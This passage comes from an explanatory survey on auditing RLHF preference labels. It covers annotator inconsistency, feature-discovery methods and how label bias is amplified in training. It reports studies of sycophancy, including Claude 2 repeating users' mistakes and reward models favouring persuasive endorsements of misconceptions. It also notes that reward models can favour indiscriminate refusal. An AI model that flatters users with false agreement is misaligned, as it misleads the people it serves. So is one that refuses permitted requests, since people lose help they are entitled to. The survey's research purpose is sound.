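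Ghafouri and colleagues considered the prompts in the other three pairs equivalent. On these pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The widest gap was between two requests for instructions to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0. A coherent view of harm could not easily explain that gap. The group also rated the first request higher, at 80 against 65 on average. That may be an effect of wording, as the researchers believe, or people may have seen a real difference, since the first request mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms and sounds more like sabotage. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. A follow-up survey found a similar sensitivity to wording, but it had only 15 participants, of whom two (13%) were inconsistent.

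### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score. For each theme, such as self-harm, they divided the variance of the person's ratings by the variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgement more permissive.

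But their score doesn't use repeated items. An annotator with steady views will look inconsistent if they rate mild questions about self-harm low and dangerous ones high, while one who condemns every prompt on the subject will look consistent. The 13-point gap could therefore be a difference between annotators who distinguish mild prompts from dangerous ones and annotators who are strict about all of them.

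To see whether this matters for small panels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flips, which would be 11% of 150 prompts, and another 11 when only the more inconsistent half voted. Together they come to 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both filters. Either way, the choice of annotators changes some verdicts, but the simulation doesn't show which verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't retrain a reward model on filtered labels, so they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

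### Objections

Some labeling errors average out over thousands of labels. One of the equivalent pairs in PluriHarms asked in two ways how to reverse-engineer an app. Between the two versions, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average rating changed by only one point. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed a random 10% of the labels in a preference dataset and found that a reward model's accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point.

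Averaging labels that contain random errors preserves which answer is preferred but shrinks its margin. Suppose 80% of careful annotators prefer one answer, a score gap of 1.4 under the Bradley–Terry model. If 40% of the labels are coin flips, the recorded preference drops to 68% and the gap to 0.75. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that favor the same answer. If the 15-point difference between the reactor prompts is an effect of wording, asking more people would only measure that effect more precisely. Many datasets have one label per item, so errors can cancel only across different items.

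Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. Inattention probably explains some of the inconsistencies, including part of what Ghafouri and colleagues call non-attitudes. The sitting typically lasted 65 minutes, with three attention checks among the prompts, and a person could pass all three and still skim a sentence about boron. But the annotators were not clicking at random. Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed attention checks, and the remaining 100 gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7. Inattention is also a less convincing explanation for the wording effects, which were rare for a harmless pair of questions about Goldman Sachs executives and common for the two technical pairs.

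Statisticians might prefer a richer noise model to a new set of categories. They can extend the Bradley–Terry model with a separate reliability for each annotator and a separate difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a response with no information needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording. A sufficiently elaborate model could make that distinction too, but like the categories, it requires repeated items, because a single label looks the same whether it came from a firm preference or a guess.

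Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five annotators make 2,000 judgements each at $0.50 per judgement, and repeating 5% of them adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. Including reworded versions of some items as well would raise the added cost to 15–25%. A full study, which would retest 20–30% of items after a week or two and include interviews, would add at least 50%.

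### How many repeats an audit needs

Suppose an auditor expects about 20% of repeated pairs to be inconsistent and wants to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the repeats are independent, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.20 \times 0.80}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

Repeats from the same person are not independent, because some people are steadier than others. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of repeats per person and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different people) to 1 (identical). If $\rho$ is 0.1, the auditor needs about 468 repeats from 47 people at ten repeats each (a multiplier of 1.9), or about 714 repeats from 36 people at 20 each (a multiplier of 2.9). The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the auditor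 would have to estimate the real one from a pilot.

Spreading repeats over many annotators is therefore better than collecting many from a few. In the $250 example, each of the five annotators repeats 100 items. With the same $\rho$, those 500 repeats would give only as much information as about 46 independent ones, and the margin of error would be nearly 12 points instead of five.

Judging individual annotators is harder still. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15–20 repeats per annotator, but for someone whose true inconsistency rate is 20%, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank the other annotators or to dismiss someone who is slightly below average. Developers also cannot easily screen annotators in advance, because age, education, politics and the other traits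 the researchers examined barely predicted who was inconsistent.

### Consistent answers to a different question

Suppose annotators compare two answers to a user who has just lost their job and asks what to do. One answer explains how to claim benefits and the other mainly consoles. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose the first every time, and one who takes it to mean supportive will choose the second. Both annotators will pass every repeat test, even if the wording or order changes. If the developer meant only one of these by "helpful", half the labels will be reliable but won't measure what the developer intended.

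An auditor can test whether annotators interpret helpfulness differently by having them rate information, comfort and practicality separately as well as choose an overall winner. If two people give the same separate ratings but choose different winners, they agree about the answers but differ over what makes an answer helpful. With enough data, the auditor can also use differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. It compares people from different groups who respond alike overall and looks for items on which the groups respond differently. If annotators in two countries agree on most items but disagree whenever an answer offers comfort instead of facts, they may be reading the instruction differently. The method will miss differences in interpretation that are equally common in every group.

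Statistics can't show whether such people understand the word differently or have different values. The difference matters because a developer should clarify the instructions for people who misunderstand them, but shouldn't correct people for valuing comfort. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10–20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

The timing of those interviews matters because people are poor at explaining choices they have already made. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One person chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, for being accurate. The experiment shows that a fluent written explanation,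 of the kind that Meta and NVIDIA collected, is weak evidence of why someone chose an answer. It doesn't show that the original choices were unstable, since nobody had to choose again. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose, and an interviewer could ask them to think aloud as they judge.

### Tired or distressed annotators

An annotator's condition may also change what they reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no evidence that the effect has occurred. Most public information about distress in this kind of work concerns content moderation and safety labelling. Some of the same people may also compare answers for training,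 and may see prompts about abuse and suicide while doing so, but public sources rarely show who does which task.

They calculate that if annotators make 20% of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by three points, say from 50% to 53%. The usual checks would miss this change. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove it. Measuring agreement between annotators won't reveal it if they all work the same shifts for the same vendor, and neither will testing the reward model on labels held back from the same pool.

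Annotators who work under shared conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent annotators. If 1,000 annotators worked in groups of 200, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ within each group, they would provide about as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

To test the hypothesis, an auditor would need a timestamp and the annotator's pseudonym for every label, along with records of each annotator's breaks, workload, previous assignments and recent share of distressing prompts. The auditor could then check whether an annotator's choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing material, while controlling for the topic, the models and any change in the instructions. Stable choices would weaken the hypothesis. Drift could also come from ordinary tiredness, and showing neutral and distressing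 prompts in random order would help to separate that from the effect of distressing material. A controlled experiment could also induce mild stress in some annotators, though it would need ethical review.

Outsiders without such records can examine only the finished models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose measuring how readily three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, offer comfort and validation. This would test their measuring tools but not their explanation, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training, and a rise in validation between versions could have come from GPT-4o's tendencies.

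### Checking for labels made with AI

An annotator who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice could pass many of these tests, because the chatbot may well make the same choice twice. Unusually consistent labels from one person are therefore a reason to look more closely.

The developer should first declare exactly where people used AI. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a study of how consistently annotators label text, includes a useful example. Its author used Claude to write code, run statistics and edit the text, and states that Claude didn't produce or alter any annotation. A developer that buys labels from thousands of strangers needs evidence to make such a statement.

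Some of that evidence is in the platform's logs, where suspicious signs include verdicts that arrive faster than anyone could read the answers and long explanations that appear all at once. Neither is proof, since an annotator may write an explanation elsewhere and paste it in, or make the choice themselves and then ask a chatbot to correct their English. An auditor should therefore treat help with the explanation separately from help with the choice.

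A more direct check uses items on which people and AI judges tend to differ. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI judges picked the personalised answer considerably more often than the users did. An auditor could mix similar items into the work, run several popular chatbots on them, and look for annotators who agree with a chatbot much more often than their colleagues do, especially when it makes an obvious mistake. Some people will honestly agree with the chatbot, so the auditor should retest these annotators under supervision, without outside tools, rather than dismiss them. The auditor could first try the check on two groups of volunteers, one working alone and one copying a chatbot on purpose, to learn how often it wrongly flags honest people.

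## Finding out which features of an answer the labels reward

An annotator may have preferred GPT-4's answer about the South African president for its accuracy, its length or its courtesy, and a single label isn't enough to tell which. Thousands of labels can narrow down the reason, because some pairs of answers differ in length but not in courtesy, and others the reverse.

### Testing a feature by name

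The simplest method is to name a feature, find the pairs in which only one answer has it, and count how often that answer won. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection used to train open reward models. When only one answer was structured, for example as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

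A regression can test several features together. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors enter prompts and compare models' answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that controlling for length and markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) changed the site's ranking of models. Arena reports that length had the largest effect of the style features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and sentiment to the list of features.

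The preference for length varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses one in which chosen answers were barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940. The preference matters more when it conflicts with accuracy or safety. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical cases, the preferred answers were longer and tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria.

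Some traits, such as confidence or politeness, are hard to count. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to mark which answer in each pair showed a trait more. It defined a trait's "strength" as the kappa between these marks and the human labels, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the answers differed on the trait. On LMArena, the strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11). In MultiPref, a dataset in which several kinds of annotator judged the same pairs, the strength of verbosity was somewhat lower for experts (about 0.31) than for non-experts (0.37) or GPT-4 Turbo (0.38).

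A list of named features contains only what somebody thought to test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a habit few people would have thought to list. One "little goblin" seemed harmless, and the habit spread without an obvious drop in any test score. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI hasn't shown that annotators' labels were responsible, but a preference dataset could reward an equally odd habit without anyone noticing.

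### Finding features that nobody named

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs no list of features. An embedding model first turns each answer in a pair into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a set of numbers that represents how the answers differ, but people can't interpret it.

To make the differences readable, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on each dataset, a small neural network that learned to rebuild every difference from 32 features. About four features were active in a typical pair. A positive value means answer A has more of the feature, a negative value means B does, and zero means the feature is irrelevant to the pair.

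At this stage the features are only numbers. For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs of answers in which it was strong and described the difference between the answers in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then read 300 other pairs and marked which answer fitted the description better. The team kept a description only if these marks correlated significantly with the feature's values. Depending on the dataset, between 16 and 31 of the 32 features passed.

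The last step relates each feature to the labels, using a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The intercept $\alpha$ accounts for any general tendency to pick A. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a feature term and a length term in place of the difference between two reward scores. Because the formula includes $\ell$, $\beta_j$ measures the feature's association with winning among pairs of answers with the same difference in length.

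In Community Alignment, Meta's dataset, the average coefficient for writing in prose instead of a list is −0.37. Raising the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{-0.37}$, or 0.69, so an answer with an even chance of winning would drop to 41%. (The paper has "log-odds" here, but the exponential multiplies the odds.) The effect looks modest because the feature is zero in 84% of pairs, which makes its standard deviation small. In the other pairs, its value is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

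Movva and colleagues therefore also report a more intuitive figure, answer A's predicted win rate when A has the feature minus its predicted win rate when B has it, with length held constant. For using prose instead of lists, the gap is −48 points. They shuffled the order of the answers, so this gap means prose won roughly 26% of the time and lists 74%. On the same scale, the 65.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for structured answers is a gap of 31 points, though they didn't adjust for length.

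### What a dataset can measure

The steps before the regression don't use the labels. They find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the features that differ between the two answers. If every candidate answer is secular, for example, a preference for religious answers isn't measurable, because annotators never get to choose one. The regression then finds expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer annotators chose.

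PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the features that labels reward depend on the candidate answers. Both projects asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. Given a prompt about abortion, for example, some models supplied information and others declined. Community Alignment's answers, which one model wrote to express diverse values, differed in substance. For example, some suggested practical steps while others suggested changes of mindset, and some were optimistic while others were critical.

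A developer can run this part of the method before paying for any labels, and replace the candidate answers if they don't vary in the intended ways. An auditor can use it to tell whether a feature shows no effect in a regression because annotators didn't care about it or because they never got to choose between answers that differed in it.

### Conflicts between datasets

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, PRISM, HH-RLHF (judgements by Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022), a collection of Reddit comments ranked by votes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used to train Tulu 3. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding. Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting did well across the datasets, but most preferences were specific to one dataset.

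| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Gap in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
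| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 points | 10% |

LMArena's voters penalised refusals more than any other feature the method found in their data, while Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred that a model refuse violent or illegal requests. PRISM's participants wanted the model to engage with controversies without taking sides too firmly. These groups had different tasks. LMArena's voters judge answers to their own requests, and someone who asks for a sexual story presumably wants one, whereas Anthropic's workers had to consider harmlessness.

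*Feedback Forensics* had already tested refusals by name on LMArena, but gave them a strength of only −0.05. The two results are compatible because strength multiplies agreement by the share of pairs that a trait distinguishes, so even a strong preference about an uncommon trait has a strength near zero. If refusals distinguish 16% of pairs, as in the table, a strength of −0.05 corresponds to a kappa of −0.31, which is a gap of 31 points in the version of kappa that Findeis and colleagues use. The samples and definitions differ, so the exact match is partly luck, but an auditor who ranked traits by strength alone could easily have overlooked LMArena's most worrying preference.

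The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable because each dataset has its own features. Movva and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 mini score the same 12 general features on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature tested. Reddit users favoured answers with a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject them.

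Developers often combine such datasets to train one reward model. The model can fit conflicting labels when the prompts differ, for example by learning that a joke suits a Reddit thread but not a question about self-harm. But when similar prompts occur in both datasets, the model can't use them to distinguish the two sources of labels, so it learns an average that depends on how many labels came from each.

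Annotators within one dataset also disagree. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for each of Community Alignment's more active annotators. The preference for lists over paragraphs was strong on average but varied more between annotators than any other preference. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A model trained on the pooled labels would learn to give those people lists.

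The short descriptions can mislead a reader who doesn't look at the answers. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability goes with a gap of −34 points. The annotators seem to have disliked irrelevant lectures. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, the rejected answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, including for users who ask about it.

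### How much the features explain

To see how much the features leave out, Movva and colleagues compared predictions based on the features with those of a reward model trained on the same labels. They scored both by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Averaged over five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but the figure was 93% on LMArena, 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF. An auditor could treat the feature list for LMArena as a fairly full account of what is predictable in its labels, but the list for HH-RLHF leaves out most of it. Part of the gap may come from ignoring the prompt, since adding information about how prompts and answers interact improved the predictions on HH-RLHF.

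Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, and a second check used these explanations, which the method does not take as input. GPT-5 judged whether each explanation mentioned any of the four features most active in the corresponding pair of answers. It found a match in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

This result is encouraging, but the test was lenient. GPT-5 was told to ignore direction, so an explanation praising a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The test shows that the features often concern what annotators talk about, but it doesn't show that they correctly capture what annotators liked. Written explanations are also weak evidence of why someone chose an answer, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed.

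### Reversing a thousand labels

Since each feature has a value for every pair, an auditor can find the labels behind a preference. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and reversed up to 1,000 of their labels so that the refusal won. They then trained a reward model on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model should score the best of four answers highest. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The paper's abstract reports this gain of 37 percentage points as "+37%". Performance on the other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't measurably change.

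The original reward model was thus much worse than chance on safety, and about a thousand labels were enough to reverse that. But the new model may have learned just to favour refusals. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for shortcuts automatically, found that answers with an apologetic refusal are almost always the preferred ones in RewardBench 2's safety questions. The benchmark would therefore reward indiscriminate refusal as well as good judgement. The team also did not train a chatbot with the new reward model, so its effect on conversations is unknown.

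Reversing labels also replaces the voters' judgement with the researchers'. That is appropriate for what Coyne calls extension, but not when the labels are meant as evidence of public opinion. Some of the refusals are also debatable. In one of the pairs where the feature is strongest, a user asked for a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it and the other declined, and reversing that label trains the reward model to prefer the refusal. An auditor should ask for the original labels, the rule for changing them and a sample of the changed pairs.

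The same labels determine which models rank highest. When the team reversed the 1,000 labels and recalculated LMArena's ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Compressing labels into written principles

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers according to written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the judgements and looks for principles that would produce them. A language model reads individual pairs of answers with their labels and proposes reasons for each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the dataset, and the principles with the most agreements minus disagreements with the labels form the constitution.

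To test a constitution, the researchers checked whether an AI judge could use it to reproduce unseen labels. They made the test hard by reversing every label in AlpacaEval, a dataset of general preferences, so that the labels favored the answers people had rejected. GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 61% with one. The principles had therefore captured something about the labels that went against the judge's default choices.

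The method finds some of the same biases in real labels. Where a principle favouring numbered lists was relevant, it predicted 73% of the choices in AlpacaEval, 62% on LMArena and 72% in PRISM. A principle favouring neutrality over information was right 58% of the time in PRISM but 41% on LMArena. Sparse autoencoders are less likely to have created the conflict, because a different method finds a similar one.

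Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features from each on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels when tested together, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering directly with specifics, and none captured the preferences in LMArena for formatting and against refusals. The settings probably explain part of this, because Findeis and colleagues found the preference for numbered lists in LMArena when they generated 400 candidate principles and picked out suspicious ones by hand. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the principles did at least as well as the features from Movva and colleagues.

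One practical advantage of written principles is that a person can delete a bad one before giving the rest to an AI judge. But quite different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, so finding one that fits doesn't show that annotators followed it. Someone could also make a group of annotators look prejudiced by choosing the least flattering constitution that fits. Findeis and colleagues warn of this danger in connection with demographic groups.

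### Letting people correct the inference

Another way to decide between explanations is to ask the person who made the choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model list reasons for choosing either of two options, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named scales. One scale for moral dilemmas runs from "public" to "private". The method finds the direction in the embeddings that corresponds to each scale, which makes it possible to describe in words what a preference model has inferred from a choice.

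In two experiments, about 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and about 450 others chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. Restricting the preference model to the named scales, rather than to the same number of random directions, improved its predictions of a person's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Twenty choices are too few to estimate a weight for each of thousands of numbers, so it helps to limit the model to considerations that people plausibly have.

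Some participants also saw three of the model's inferences after each choice and could correct them. For dilemmas, removing wrong inferences improved accuracy by a further 4.5 points. For films, it made no detectable difference (−0.7 points), yet participants still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections. People may therefore approve of a corrected description of their preferences even when it predicts their choices no better than the uncorrected one.

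If the approach works for chatbot answers, an annotator could confirm that they chose the Ramaphosa answer because it gave the right name rather than because of its length, and the developer could store the correction with the label. Wojtowicz and colleagues haven't tested this with people. They derived 15 scales for chatbot answers, such as conciseness and emotional resonance, but these captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% for dilemmas.

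### Cause, correctness and AI-written descriptions

All of these methods find features that correlate with an answer being chosen, but those features may not be why annotators chose it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes this problem in causal terms. A dataset records which of two answers an annotator chose, but not which they would have chosen if one had been shorter or less formal.

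Rewriting answers to change one feature comes closer to showing whether people reward that feature itself. For each of five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. Because GPT-4o wrote both versions, its general tendencies should affect them equally. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Their choices were more closely associated with structure than those in the training data were, and less closely associated with jargon. People therefore seem to like structure for its own sake, whereas jargon's small advantage in the training data may have come from whatever usually accompanies it. Bharadwaj and colleagues caution that isolating a feature also makes it more noticeable.

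The effect of length is harder to isolate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two outputs was the better one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The researchers reversed the length difference in a set of pairs and brought back 12 annotators to judge them, but concluded that they still couldn't separate a bias towards length from a preference for quality, since a longer output may contain more useful analysis. If annotators value thoroughness and thorough answers are longer, a regression that holds length constant attributes part of that reasonable preference to length.

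Whether correlations are enough evidence depends on the auditor's question. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the annotators' choices. Correlations are therefore enough to warn a developer about what a model might pick up, but not to conclude that annotators are biased or to justify retraining the annotators.

A larger gap is that the method may miss whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues left out questions with right answers partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is true. For the two answers about South Africa, the method might detect that one is longer and more cautious and recommends checking a source, but not that Ramaphosa is the right name. If annotators chose correct answers, and those answers also tended to sound careful, the regression would attribute their choices to the caution. *Feedback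 Forensics* has an AI model judge which answer is more accurate, but the result is limited by that model's knowledge.

The descriptions also depend on the AI models that write and check them. Movva and colleagues found that the correlation between a feature's values and GPT-5 mini's reading of its description averaged 0.33, so a phrase such as "refuses user's request" captures only part of what the feature measures. The wording can also imply a judgement. *Inverse Constitutional AI* lists a preference for answers that are "overly lengthy", but another model might have written "thorough" about the same pairs. Movva and colleagues treat descriptions as a starting point and advise reading pairs across the range of a feature's values.

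An audit can miss rare features entirely. *Inverse Constitutional AI* by default discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data, and a set of 32 features can include few unusual ones. Yet *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples can produce a significant bias in a reward model even when they make up less than 1% of the data. Using more features helps. With 128 features instead of 32, Movva and colleagues found 72 distinct ones in Community Alignment instead of 24, though there were also more duplicates to read through. Even 128 features might not reveal a preference for goblins if they appeared in one answer in a thousand.

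## Tracing annotator bias into the reward model and the trained model

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. One answer agrees and explains how an inactive body converts the tissue. Another says that muscle can't become fat, though people can lose muscle. If annotators even slightly prefer the first answer, training may make the model habitually agree with users. This behaviour, called sycophancy, is a well-studied example of bias passing from labels to a trained model, though each study covers only part of that process.

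### Early evidence that labels reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this lean in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, and a regression related the results to the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. Agreement depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so a method that compares only the two answers, such as Movva and colleagues' method, could easily miss it.

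The researchers then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which had learned partly from these labels. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. They deliberately made the test severe by using endorsements that another reward model had rated the best of 4,096 attempts. The Claude 2 reward model scored the persuasive endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

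The effect on behaviour was mixed. When the team sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and during that stage it increasingly tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes. Knowing that the labels and the reward model were biased therefore wasn't enough to predict whether sycophancy would increase or decrease.

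### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when agreement rises. They start from the training objective in the first section, with its drift penalty $\beta$. Let $k = 1/\beta$ be the optimisation pressure. (Their paper uses $\beta$ for this inverse.) For a prompt that contains a false belief, let $g$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The best solution of the objective then satisfies

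$$P_{\text{trained}}(\text{agree}) - P_{\text{base}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{kr}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{kr}\right]}$$

The covariance and the average are both over the base model's answers to the prompt. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when endorsing answers tend to have larger values of $e^{kr}$.

The first section's rule covers the odds between two answers, and the formula extends it to two groups of answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $M_1/M_0$, where $M_1$ is the average of $e^{kr}$ over endorsing answers and $M_0$ is the average over correcting ones. Under weak pressure, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, so only the average rewards matter. The reward tilt is the average reward for endorsing answers minus the average for correcting ones. Weak pressure makes the model more sycophantic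 if the tilt is positive and less sycophantic if it is negative.

Suppose annotators prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time when they compare any endorsing answer about muscle with any correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, all answers within a group then have the same reward, and the reward gap between the two groups is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. Each unit of pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

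| Base model agrees | At pressure 1 | At pressure 5 | At pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% of the time | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that there is little to amplify when the base model is confident of the facts. The second row suggests that this confidence protects a model under weak pressure but not under strong pressure.

Best-of-$N$ selection, which samples $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, has a similar effect but uses only the ranking of the answers. In this example, it would choose an endorsing answer whenever at least one sample endorsed the belief. With four samples, that would happen 76% of the time ($1 - 0.7^4$), even if annotators had preferred endorsement by only 51% to 49%. In practice, the scores of endorsing and non-endorsing answers overlap, which weakens the effect.

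### From labels to reward tilt

A label can directly teach the reward model to favour endorsement or correction only if it compares one with the other. Shapira and colleagues call such comparisons mixed pairs. To summarise them, they convert the share of annotators who prefer the endorsing answer in each pair into log-odds and take the average:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{endorsing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right]$$

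$B$ equals the reward tilt if the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. If the Bradley–Terry model fits poorly, $B$ and the tilt can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-answer case in which $B$ is 0.316 and the tilt is −0.066. They also prove that the tilt must be positive if $B$ is large enough compared with the error in the fit.

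Counting which side wins more often can give the wrong sign. Suppose that in 90% of mixed pairs, 56% of annotators prefer the endorsing answer, while in the other 10% only 5% do, perhaps because those answers endorse something dangerous. Endorsement wins the majority in nine pairs out of ten, and it also wins 50.9% of all labels. But the log-odds are 0.241 for the first group and −2.944 for the second, so

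$$B = 0.9 \times 0.241 + 0.1 \times (-2.944) = -0.077$$

The few heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins, and the reward tilt is negative.

The tilt is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Suppose the heavy defeats all come from the worst tenth of the endorsing answers and every correction has the same reward. If agreement starts at 30%, weak pressure lowers it, but never below 29.9%. Agreement is 33% at pressure 1 and 56% at pressure 5, because training has removed the terrible endorsements and now favours the mild ones. An auditor should therefore compare the average rewards and also compare $M_1$ with $M_0$ at the pressure the developer used.

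Most preference datasets aren't suitable for computing $B$ directly. If a pair has only one label, or three or four that all agree, the measured preference is 0% or 100% and the log-odds are infinite. An auditor would need many labels for each mixed pair, or a statistical model that pools similar pairs. The auditor would also need answers from the base model, because $B$ and the tilt both depend on which answers it tends to write.

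### Measuring the tilt

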